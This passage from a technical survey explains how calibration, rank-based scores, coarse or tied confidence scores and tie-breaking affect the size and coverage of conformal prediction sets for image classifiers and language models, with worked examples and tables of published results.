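Xi and colleagues trained a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. They used 2,000 labelled images to fit the recalibration, another 2,000 to set the threshold and 6,000 to test the sets, and repeated this 20 times. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.79 to 3.62 percentage points. With a 90% coverage target, the average APS set grew from 4.91 labels to 6.69 and the average RAPS set from 2.56 to 3.58, while coverage stayed at 90%. Five other calibration methods also improved calibration and enlarged the sets, again with 90% coverage. Mixup, a training method,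 enlarged the sets most, giving APS sets that averaged 12.5 labels.

Dabah and Tirer also used separate data to fit the temperature and set the threshold, and ran 100 random splits. They measured how evenly the sets covered the classes with a class gap, which is the average distance from 90% coverage among the 5% of classes furthest from it. A lower gap is better.

| Dataset and model | T | LAC size | APS size | APS class gap (points) |
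|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

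Average coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout. The growth in set size was spread across many images rather than coming from a few extreme ones. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger APS sets, about half kept the same size, and a few got slightly smaller sets.

The last column shows that the extra labels came with more even coverage across classes in all six cases, which is what APS is for. When Dabah and Tirer varied the temperature from 0.3 to 2 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, higher temperatures gave larger sets but more even coverage. The temperature that calibrates the model is just one point on this trade-off. They recommend using it for the confidence shown to the user and choosing a separate temperature for the prediction sets.

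The claim that calibration enlarges adaptive sets therefore applies to calibration that softens probabilities. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a check, because calibration there softened one network's probabilities and sharpened those of two others. APS and RAPS sets grew for the softened network, and the paper attributes the differences between the networks to the direction of the adjustment. Calibration had a negligible effect on LAC.

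Xi and colleagues went further and chose the temperature to make APS sets small. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, this gave T = 0.705 and cut the average set from 9.06 labels to 4.79. They offer a theorem to explain this, but it shows only that an upper limit on the average size falls as the temperature falls. The actual size could still rise, and at extremely low temperatures it did, because the computer rounded small probabilities to zero.

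### Throwing the probabilities away

A user could avoid the harm from small probabilities by dropping them. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) replaces every probability in the APS score with the same constant, so the score depends only on an answer's rank within its question and a random fraction. On ImageNet with the Inception network and a 90% coverage target, this reduced the average set from 88.18 labels to 6.33.

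Temperature does not change a score based only on rank, and neither does any other distortion that keeps the order of answers within each question. But the size of a set then no longer shows how hard the question is. Huang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited calibration data, each set contains either k or k − 1 answers, where k is the smallest number of top answers that reaches the target coverage.

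*Trustworthy Classification Through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (Luo and Zhou, 2024) gives an example with ten classes. The correct label is ranked first on 60% of the labelled examples, second on 26% and third on 6%. The top two labels therefore cover 86% and the top three cover 92%. To reach 90%, the prediction set must include the third label on two-thirds of new examples, which gives an average of 2.67 labels per set. Huang's rank-only score adds the third label to randomly chosen examples, while Luo and Zhou add it to the examples where the model's probability for that label is highest. Their method therefore uses the probabilities only to choose between sets of two and three labels.

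Huang and colleagues wanted sets that were small on easy images and larger on hard ones, so they put one probability back. Their method, *sorted adaptive prediction sets* or SAPS, keeps the probability of the top answer, $p_{\max}$. The top answer scores a random fraction u of $p_{\max}$, and an answer at rank r ≥ 2 scores

$$p_{\max} + (r-2+u)\,\lambda,$$

where λ is a constant that the user tunes on separate labelled data. When the model is confident, $p_{\max}$ is high, all the lower-ranked answers start from a high score, and few of them get in.

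On ImageNet with a 90% coverage target, SAPS sets averaged 2.98 labels across a range of classifiers, and APS sets averaged 20.95. This sevenfold difference exaggerates the advantage of SAPS, partly because Huang and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to every classifier, which tends to enlarge APS sets. RAPS, a stronger competitor, averaged 3.29 labels with the same scaling, so SAPS sets were about 9% smaller. The main comparison also leaves out LAC, which had the smallest sets in all of Dabah and Tirer's tests.

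Probability values can still be useful. SAPS gave its smallest sets for ResNet152 at a temperature of about 1.3, which also calibrated the model best. Accurate confidence in the top answer helped because SAPS relies on it to separate easy images from hard ones.

### From image classifiers to language models

These effects are largest when there are hundreds of possible labels, so they should be much weaker on a multiple-choice question with four options. Xi and colleagues' text experiments fit this. They attached classifiers to two older language models, BERT and GPT-Neo, and again chose the temperature to make APS sets small. On AG News, with four topics, the average set for BERT shrank only from 2.11 to 1.89. On DBpedia, with 14 categories, the average set for GPT-Neo shrank from 3.17 to 2.18.

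Next-token prediction is closer to the ImageNet case, since a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied APS here with a restricted vocabulary and tried five temperatures from 0.05 to 1. The best was 0.1, which sharpens the probabilities very strongly and gave 89.7% coverage against a target of 90%. The temperature was tuned on the calibration set, so the exact guarantee no longer applied, although choosing among five values probably did little harm.

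Vision-language models behave similarly. *LATA* (2026), a study of medical models of this kind, applied temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4 to both labelled and new cases. APS and RAPS sets grew as the temperature rose, while the size of LAC sets hardly changed.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied LAC and APS to open and closed language models answering medical exam questions, with a 90% coverage target. Under both scores, the prediction sets tended to be smaller where accuracy was higher. But on one of the two datasets, adding solved examples to the prompt made LAC sets slightly smaller and left APS sets about the same size.

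All of these tests used the model's internal probabilities. For a black-box model, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) ranks each question's answers by frequency and uses the rank of the first acceptable answer as the score, so the frequencies matter only through the order they give the answers. Sets containing just the most frequent answer met any coverage target up to 94.6% with GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but only up to 66.5% with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark.

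## Why coarse confidence enlarges prediction sets

Squaring every score does not change the prediction sets because different scores stay different, but rounding can make different scores equal. If a user rounds scores up to the next multiple of 0.25, then 0.38 and 0.45 both become 0.50, and any threshold that includes one also includes the other. The coverage guarantee still holds because its proof allows ties, but the sets can only stay the same or grow.

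### Rounding can add answers but never removes one

A function g is *non-decreasing* if a larger input never gives a smaller output. It may give different inputs the same output, unlike a strictly increasing function, which is how rounding creates ties. Let s be the original, fine score and g(s) the coarse one. The fine threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, as before.

1. Sort the calibration questions by fine score. Their coarse scores are then in order too, because g never reverses two scores. The k-th smallest coarse score is therefore g(q), and this is the coarse threshold.
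2. Take any answer in the fine set. Its score satisfies s ≤ q.
3. Then g(s) ≤ g(q), so the answer is also in the coarse set.

If k is larger than n, both thresholds are infinite and both sets contain every answer.

The coarse set therefore contains the fine set for every question. It can add only answers whose fine scores are above q and that g maps to the same value as q.

In the nine-question example, rounding up to multiples of 0.25 turns the calibration scores into six 0.25s, two 0.50s and one 0.75. At α = 0.2 the threshold is still the eighth smallest score, which is now 0.50.

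| | Score | Rounded score | In the fine set? | In the coarse set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.41 | 0.50 | | |
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.38 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| D | 0.90 | 1.00 | no | no |

Answer C previously missed the threshold by 0.04. Its score now equals the threshold, so the prediction set grows from {A, B} to {A, B, C}.

The cost depends on the error level:

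| Error level | Fine threshold | Fine set | Coarse threshold | Coarse set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | empty | 0.25 | empty |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | {A} | 0.50 | {A, B, C} |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | {A, B} | 0.50 | {A, B, C} |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | {A, B, C} | 0.75 | {A, B, C} |

Ties can enlarge the prediction set only when they occur at the threshold. Six of the nine calibration scores are tied at 0.25, but those ties have no effect at α = 0.2, because the threshold is not 0.25. The coarse score also makes the size of the set less responsive to the error level. Lowering the coverage target from 90% to 70% would shorten the list with the fine score, but leaves the same three answers with the coarse one.

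Using more confidence levels is guaranteed to give smaller sets only when one grid subdivides the other, as multiples of 0.05 subdivide multiples of 0.25. Multiples of 0.20 are closer together than multiples of 0.25 but can still give larger sets. For example, rounding up to a multiple of 0.20 moves a threshold of 0.41 to 0.60, so the set includes an answer with a score of 0.55, which also rounds to 0.60. On the 0.25 grid, the threshold rounds to 0.50 and the answer's score to 0.75, so the answer is excluded.

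Rounding the answers themselves has a similar effect when they are numbers. *Discretized conformal prediction for efficient distribution-free inference* (Chen, Chun and Barber, 2017) studies this for full conformal prediction, where it is impossible to refit the model for every possible number. Rounding keeps the coverage guarantee, but the prediction interval is always at least as wide as the gap between neighboring rounded values. A better version in the same paper fits the model to rounded answers but measures its errors on the unrounded ones, so intervals can be narrower than that gap.

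### How far coverage can exceed the target

Sets that contain more answers contain the correct one more often. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties add a term to this limit:

$$\text{coverage} \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} + \epsilon_{\text{tie}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tie}}$ is the probability that the new correct answer has the same score as at least one calibration question. For a coarse score this bound is nearly useless. With three possible scores and 500 labelled questions, a tie is almost certain, so the right-hand side is well above 100%.

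A sharper bound counts only the ties at the threshold. Put the new correct answer's score together with the n calibration scores, and let q* be the k-th smallest of all n + 1. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is at or below q*. By definition, at most k − 1 scores are strictly below q*. If M of them are equal to it, at most k − 1 + M are at or below it. The new score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and k − 1 is less than (n + 1)(1 − α), so

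$$\text{coverage} \;\le\; \frac{k-1+E[M]}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{E[M]}{n+1},$$

where E[M] is the average of M. Without ties M is 1, which gives back the earlier limit.

Angelopoulos and colleagues leave a bound of this kind as an exercise. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest block of tied scores in the sample instead of the block at the threshold. Their bound is simpler to state but can be much looser. In the rounded example, the largest block of calibration scores has six members, while the block at the threshold has two.

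### An example with three levels

Suppose every question has four options, and a score assigns each option one of three levels, with level 1 the most plausible. The calibration set is so large that the user knows the following shares almost exactly.

| Level | Share of correct answers | Wrong answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.1 |

Level 1 alone covers 70%, short of the 90% target, so the threshold is level 2. This raises coverage to 70% + 25% = 95%. The average set then contains 0.95 correct answers and 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 wrong ones, for a size of 1.85.

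With this score, a fixed threshold can achieve only 70%, 95% or 100% coverage. A user who asks for 71% also gets 95%. This exceeds the request by 24 percentage points, just under the 25 that the sharper bound allows because a quarter of the correct answers are tied at level 2. A user who asks for 96% gets all four options every time.

At a target of 70%, coarseness causes no overcoverage if the shares are known exactly. The threshold is level 1, coverage is exactly 70%, and the average set has 0.8 answers. But in about half of random samples of 500 labelled questions, slightly fewer than 70% of the correct answers will be at level 1, which moves the threshold to level 2. Averaged over all samples of this size, coverage would be about 83%.

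### Breaking ties at random

The user in this example could reach 90% coverage by including every level-1 answer and including each level-2 answer with probability 0.8. Coverage is then 70% + 0.8 × 25% = 90%, and the average set size falls from 1.85 to 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.05 = 1.64. Of the 0.21 answers removed per question on average, 0.05 are correct and 0.16 are wrong.

*Smoothed* conformal prediction finds the right probability automatically. For each candidate answer, let G be the number of calibration scores above the candidate's score, and let T be the number equal to it, plus one for the candidate itself. The user draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and keeps the candidate if

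$$\frac{G+\xi\,T}{n+1} > \alpha.$$

Setting ξ to 1 gives the ordinary counting rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a random ξ, coverage is exactly 1 − α, with or without ties. To see why, suppose that L of the n + 1 scores are below q* and M are equal to it. The new correct answer scores below q* with probability L/(n + 1), and the rule then always keeps it. It ties with q* with probability M/(n + 1), and working through the inequality shows that the rule then keeps it with probability

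$$\frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)-L}{M}.$$

Above q*, the rule never keeps it. The total is

$$\frac{L}{n+1}+\frac{M}{n+1}\cdot\frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)-L}{M}=1-\alpha.$$

Smoothing also removes the small excess coverage that comes from rounding k up. In the earlier case with nine labelled questions and a 75% target, it lowers coverage from 80% to exactly 75%.

*DANCE* (2026) randomises in another way. Its score is based on ranks, which often tie, so it adds a random number smaller than 1 to each rank to restore the usual upper bound on coverage. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, attach a random number to every score and compare these numbers only when two scores are equal. They point out that ties are frequent even with the probabilities of ordinary neural networks, although researchers often overlook them. These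 ties probably occur because the computer rounds a very confident network's probabilities to exactly 0 or 1.

Many users will still not want a random set. In the rounded nine-question example at α = 0.2, answers A, B and C have the same score, with one calibration score above it and two equal to it. The rule keeps each answer if (1 + 3ξ)/10 > 0.2, which means ξ > 1/3. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that it is common to use the same ξ for all candidates. The user then gets {A, B, C} two times out of three and an empty set otherwise. With a separate ξ for each candidate, the set could be {A, C} on one run and {B} on the next, even though all three answers have the same score.

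A doctor who ran the same case twice could therefore get two different lists of diagnoses, and would struggle to explain why one of them omits a disease. Saving the random seed makes the result reproducible but no less arbitrary. Randomness also lets someone rerun the procedure until an unwelcome answer disappears, which voids the coverage guarantee.

Software often leaves randomisation off by default. *pyconformal* (2026) includes an audit of conformal prediction libraries on synthetic data. With ten classes and a 90% target, MAPIE's default versions of APS and RAPS covered 97.5% and 96.9%, and their sets were about 20% larger than the randomised ones. PUNCC's non-randomised APS covered 99.2%. Randomisation in these methods does more than break ties, so these results don't isolate the effect of ties, but the trade-off is the same. The audit classes these defaults as choices, not errors.

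### Breaking ties with a second score

A user who doesn't want to break ties randomly can use another signal instead. Each answer gets a pair of scores (s, t), where s is the coarse score and t is any other score that might help, such as the confidence the model gives when asked in a second way. The user compares pairs by s first, and by t only if the s values are equal.

Coverage holds because the original proof requires only a consistent order. *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles* (2024) proves this for scores with several numbers. The second score, t, must meet the same conditions in the proof as the first. Random tie-breaking with added noise is the special case in which t is a random number. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) uses such pairs of scores in its coverage proof.

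Breaking ties in s with a second score never enlarges a prediction set. The pair (s, second score), in dictionary order, is a fine score, and s is a non-decreasing function of it because moving up that order never lowers the first entry. By the containment result, the set built from s alone contains the set built from the pairs.

In the rounded example, suppose the two calibration questions at 0.50 have second scores of 0.2 and 0.6. The eighth smallest pair is then (0.50, 0.6). If A, B and C have second scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5, the set is {A, C}. This differs from the original fine set {A, B} but is still inside {A, B, C}.

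The quality of the second score determines how much the user saves. In the three-level example, these are the possibilities at a 90% target:

| Treatment of level-2 answers | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Include all | 95% | 1.85 |
| Second score puts every wrong answer first | 90% | 1.80 |
| Random, probability 0.8 | 90% | 1.64 |
| Second score puts every correct answer first | 90% | 1.00 |

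The smallest set size comes from 0.9 correct answers plus the 0.1 wrong answers at level 1, which no tie-breaker at level 2 can remove. Even the worst second score produces smaller sets than including everything, although they are larger than those from breaking ties at random. A user who does not know whether t is informative may prefer to test it on separate labelled questions first.

### Recalibration that creates ties

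Recalibrating the confidence can also create ties. *Isotonic regression*, a popular recalibration method, fits the non-decreasing function that best maps confidence to accuracy on labelled data. Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and its answers score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. The function cannot decrease from the second score to the third, so the method replaces both with their average. The recalibrated confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so five distinct values become three.

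The fitted function is usually a staircase of this kind. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes isotonic calibration as sorting predictions into bins determined by the data. In one example from *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023), the fitted function takes only 10 different values, although the original predictions have no ties.

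If the user applies one such function to the confidence in every answer, the containment result applies. The recalibrated confidence may be more accurate, but the prediction sets are at least as large as before. (This no longer holds if the user then rescales the confidences to add up to 1 for each question.)

This result is compatible with a theorem in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) that seems to contradict it. The theorem concerns the ROC curve, which here plots the share of correct answers above a confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cutoff. Isotonic regression replaces this curve with its convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging curve around it, so at any given coverage the share of wrong answers included is the same or lower. But the corners of the new curve were already on the old one, and reaching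 the straight lines between them requires breaking ties at random. Doing so can give smaller sets on average than the original score did, if the original order within a step was worse than chance. The theorem applies to the data used for the fit, so some of the gain may vanish on new questions.

The user can get accurate confidence without larger sets by reporting the recalibrated confidence and using the original confidence to break ties. This restores the original order exactly, so the prediction sets are the same as before.

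### When everything ties

The coarsest score gives every answer the same value. The threshold then equals that value, so every prediction set contains every answer. *Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) uses this case in a proof. With a constant score, the share of scores at least as high as the candidate's is always 1, so no error level below 1 excludes any answer. Every other score gives sets that are no larger, since a constant is a coarser version of any score.

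When every answer has the same confidence score, smoothing restores exact coverage but does not make the prediction sets useful. With a 90% target and one random number shared by all the answers, the user gets every option 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. With a separate random number for each answer, the sets are as large on average as those from a purely random score.

Prediction sets can include every possible answer even when the score varies. This can happen when more than a share α of the correct answers have the worst possible score, because the threshold is then the worst score too. *Smoothing-Based Conformal Prediction for Balancing Efficiency and Interpretability* (2025) describes an example with numerical answers, where the score comes from an estimated probability density. When the estimate is poor, it is exactly zero at many of the true answers. If it is zero for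 more than a share α of the calibration cases, the set can become the whole range of possible answers, with coverage close to 100%. Adding small random values brings coverage back to the target. Smoothing the density estimate does too, and it also gives a more informative order.

### Coarse scores in a language-model cascade

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) provides evidence from language models. In its system, a small model answers first, and a larger model takes over unless the small model's prediction set contains exactly one answer. Each answer's score is 1 minus its frequency over 16 samples, so the score has 17 possible values. Dou, Lian and Li tested pairs of models from four open families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 30% of each for calibration.

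The following are the percentages of questions on which the final set missed the correct answer, for the two Llama models:

| Benchmark | Error level 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-Eval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 29.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 29.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | 8.7 | 21.0 | 29.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.9 | 30.8 |
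| MedMCQA | 0.0 | 13.0 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 20.7 |

Some of the miss rates are above the error level. This doesn't contradict the coverage guarantee, which applies to each model's sets separately. The cascade chooses between two sets, so the worst-case limit on its miss rate is twice the error level.

On MMLU-Pro, the cascade missed none of 8,423 test questions at an error level of 10%, and 19.4% of them at 20%. A score without ties would have missed close to 10% at the 10% level. The jump resembles the three-level example, where coverage goes from 95% to 100% with no value in between. Across all four families, 22 of the 72 combinations of family and benchmark had a miss rate of zero at the 10% level.

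Dou and colleagues attribute miss rates below the error level to ties at the threshold. When there are no misses, the tied score is probably 1, the worst possible score, which an answer gets if it appears in none of the 16 samples. If the correct answer scores 1 on more than 10% of the calibration questions, every option is included in the prediction set. The small Llama model's sets fit this explanation. At the 10% error level, its median set contained all four options on GPQA-Diamond and all ten on MMLU-Pro, and none of its sets on either benchmark contained only one answer.

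Dou and colleagues keep tied answers in the set and expect this to enlarge the sets only slightly. That may be true on easy benchmarks, but a set of all ten options is as large as it can be. Coarseness is only part of the reason for such large sets. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model with 3 billion parameters would need large sets on them even with a very fine score. On the benchmarks where the small Phi model had the same problem, Dou and colleagues judge that more samples or token probabilities would make the sets smaller but would not remove the model's real uncertainty. They also state, without measuring the difference, that token probabilities give smaller sets at the same error level. The experiment therefore clearly shows that ties cause overcoverage, but not how many of the extra answers they account for.

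### Coarse scores that also misorder answers

The containment result compares a fine score with a rounded version of the same score. A black-box model's stated confidence is not a rounded version of its token probabilities, and it can rank two answers differently. Suppose token probabilities give A and B scores of 0.30 and 0.38, and the threshold is 0.41, so both are in the set. The model then states 40% confidence in A and 60% in B, which gives scores of 0.60 and 0.40. If the threshold for stated confidence is 0.50, the set contains B but not A, which no rounding of the first score could produce.

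Answer frequency has the same limitation, even if it estimates the model's own probabilities. In ten samples, an answer with a probability of 45% will sometimes appear less often than one with a probability of 40%.

In such cases, neither set has to contain the other, and the coarse score could give smaller sets if it ranks answers better. The result on tie-breaking has no such exception, because its fine score always includes the coarse one. A user can therefore measure how much ties enlarge the sets for any score by comparing its sets with and without random tie-breaking. To measure the effect of a wrong order, the user has to compare how well different scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

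## How well a score ranks answers and how large the sets become

When each question has one correct answer, the average set size equals the coverage plus the average number of wrong answers per set. At 90% coverage, correct answers contribute 0.9 to the average size and wrong answers make up the rest. A better score can reduce only the number of wrong answers.

The difference between scores can be large. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied split conformal prediction to two language models, Qwen and Jais. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, but set size followed accuracy. These are the averages at a target of 90%, with rescaled probabilities:

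| Model and language | Share of the options in the set | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 67% |

With a random score, the sets would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so Jais's sets in Arabic excluded almost no more options than random sets would.

### When a wrong answer gets in

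Under the counting rule from earlier, a candidate is in the set if the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own, after a small correction, is above α. Statisticians call this corrected share the candidate's *p-value*.

In the nine-question example, answers A to D have p-values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Answer C is in the set exactly when the error level is below 0.2, which is a fifth of all possible error levels. If A is the correct answer, the set contains an average of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 wrong answers (B, C and D) over all error levels.

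The calibration scores all belong to correct answers, so a wrong answer enters the prediction set when enough correct answers to other questions look at least as implausible. This can happen because the wrong answer looks plausible and has a low score. It can also happen when the wrong answer has a fairly high score, if the correct answers to hard questions have even higher ones and raise the threshold.

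### Wrong answers and AUC

The *AUC* of a score is the area under the ROC curve from the previous section. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower, and therefore better, score than a randomly chosen wrong answer to another question, with a tie counting as half. A score that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a random one 0.5.

With a very large calibration set and random tie-breaking, AUC determines the number of wrong answers averaged over all error levels:

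1. Take a wrong answer with score s. Its p-value is the share of correct answers scoring above s, plus a random fraction of the share scoring exactly s.
2. The answer is in the set whenever α is below its p-value. If α runs evenly from 0 to 1, the answer is in the set for a share of error levels equal to its p-value.
3. The random fraction averages one half. Averaged over all wrong answers, the p-value is therefore the probability that a correct answer scores worse than a wrong one, with ties counting half. This is 1 − AUC.
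4. If each question has m wrong candidates, the total is m times as large.

Writing W(α) for the average number of wrong answers in the set at error level α,

$$\int_0^1 W(\alpha)\,d\alpha = m\,(1-\mathrm{AUC}).$$

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* that the average set size over all error levels equals the average sum of the p-values. They call the part of this sum that comes from wrong answers *observed fuzziness*. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists it as a measure of efficiency alongside average set size. Dividing observed fuzziness by the number of wrong candidates gives 1 − AUC.

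The identity changes slightly if the user keeps every tied answer, as ordinary split conformal prediction does. A tie then counts fully against the score, so the total becomes

$$m\left(1-\mathrm{AUC}+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})\right),$$

where P(tie) is the probability that a correct answer and a wrong answer to another question have the same score. This separates the cost of a poor order from the cost of coarseness.

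In the three-level example from the previous section, a correct answer beats a wrong one 85.2% of the time and ties with it 12.5% of the time, so the AUC is 0.914. With three wrong options per question, the formulas give 0.26 wrong answers with random tie-breaking and 0.45 without it. The same numbers come from averaging over the coverage targets directly:

| Coverage target | Share of all targets | Wrong answers, ties kept | Wrong answers, ties broken at random |
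|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 70% | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.05 on average |
| 70 to 95% | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 on average |
| 95 to 100% | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.95 on average |
| All targets | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Across all error levels, ties account for somewhat less than half of the wrong answers in this example. The rest come from the order of the scores, so random tie-breaking cannot remove them.

### The same AUC with different sets

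The identity weights coverage targets of 10% and 90% equally, although hardly anyone wants 10% coverage. Two scores with the same AUC can give very different sets at the target a user cares about.

Suppose again that each question has four options. Score X ranks 80% of the correct answers above every wrong answer and the other 20% below every wrong answer. A model that is accurate on most of the material and badly wrong on the rest would produce something like this. Score Y ranks 20% of the wrong answers above every correct answer and the other 80% below every correct answer. A model might produce this pattern if it gave high confidence to a few tempting wrong answers but always gave the correct answer reasonable confidence. Both scores have an AUC of 0.8.

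| | AUC | Average set size at 70% coverage | Average set size at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Score Y | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Score X is better at 70% coverage but almost useless at 90%, where the threshold has to include correct answers that the score ranks below all the others. Results at high coverage targets depend on the questions the model handles worst, and AUC can fail to show how badly it does on them.

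A formula from Huang and colleagues makes the same point for their score based only on an answer's rank within its question. Let $A_k$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is among the model's top k, and let k be the smallest number for which $A_k$ reaches the target. With a large calibration set, the average set size is

$$k-1+\frac{(1-\alpha)-A_{k-1}}{A_k-A_{k-1}}.$$

Only two accuracies affect the size of the sets, the ones just below and just above the target. In the earlier ten-class example, the top two labels covered 86% and the top three covered 92%. Raising the model's ordinary accuracy from 60% to 80% without changing those two figures would improve the AUC but leave the sets the same size.

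Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, proposes comparing scores by their average set size over a range of error levels. Over the full range, this average is the sum of p-values that Vovk and colleagues analysed in 2016, although Boman knows of no earlier measure that combines error level and set size in one number. Boman's more useful suggestion is to restrict the range to error levels below the model's own error rate, which for a classifier with 93% accuracy means α from 0 to 0.07. A user who accepts a higher error level could simply take the model's top answer. Someone who has already chosen a target error level can instead measure set size at that level on separate labelled questions.

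### The score with the smallest sets

The best possible score is the true probability of each answer, which is why LAC does so well when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, consider every rule that assigns sets of answers to questions and misses at most a share α of the time. The rule with the smallest average set includes an answer y to a question x exactly when

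$$p(y \mid x) \ge t,$$

where p(y | x) is the true probability that y is correct and t is one threshold for all questions, chosen to give coverage of 1 − α. If many correct answers have a probability of exactly t, the rule may need random tie-breaking there.

Vovk and colleagues show that the true probability is the best score at every error level. It also has the lowest observed fuzziness, so by the identity above it has the highest AUC. However, AUC is an unreliable guide for comparing two imperfect scores.

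Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, extend the result to calibration sets of any size. They treat the decision on each candidate as a statistical test, where rejecting a candidate leaves it out of the set. Leaving out the correct answer is a false alarm, and the coverage guarantee limits how often this happens. Average set size is proportional to how often the test fails to reject an answer drawn at random from all the candidates. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a given false-alarm rate, then gives the best score as 1/p(y | x), which ranks answers in the same order as 1 − p(y | x). No other method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data, conformal or not, produces smaller sets on average than conformal prediction with this score.

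Nobody has the true probabilities. For a factual question with one fixed answer, they are all 0 or 1, and a user who knew them would not need a prediction set. A more practical version replaces x with what the user can observe about a candidate, such as the model's stated confidence in it and how often the model repeats it. By the same argument, the best score is then the probability that an answer is correct given those observations. Adding an informative observation can make the best sets smaller, unlike merely rewriting an existing one.

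Labelled data can help estimate that probability. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, train a small classifier to predict whether a language model's response is correct. Its inputs are existing confidence scores and the language model's record on the most similar questions in a labelled reference set. They report that the classifier consistently outperforms the original scores. They also describe it as compatible with conformal methods, which need a score as input. Combining the two would require separate labelled questions to set the threshold, and a prediction for every candidate answer instead of only the model's response.

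Scoring answers by their true probability gives the smallest sets on average, but users can have other aims. In an example from Vovk and colleagues, three answers have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the coverage target is 80%. Scoring by true probability always returns the top two answers. Another score treats the two lower answers as tied and, with random tie-breaking, returns all three answers 60% of the time and only the top one 40% of the time. Its sets are larger on average, at 2.2 answers, but the single-answer sets might suit a system like the cascade of Dou and colleagues, which accepts a small model's output only when its set has exactly one answer.

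### Fine scores that rank no better

A user can improve a score's ranking quality without improving its fineness, or the reverse. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured both properties for stated confidence and for six ways of combining several queries. They used nine language models and three datasets of yes/no tasks: reading comprehension, biomedical questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. After they removed two pairs of model and dataset with too many unreadable responses, 25 pairs remained.

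They first converted each stated confidence into a probability of "yes", so a "no" given with 95% confidence became 5%. The resulting scores often ranked cases well but were very coarse. The median number of distinct confidence levels was 6, and in the median pair 58% of the cases had the most common level.

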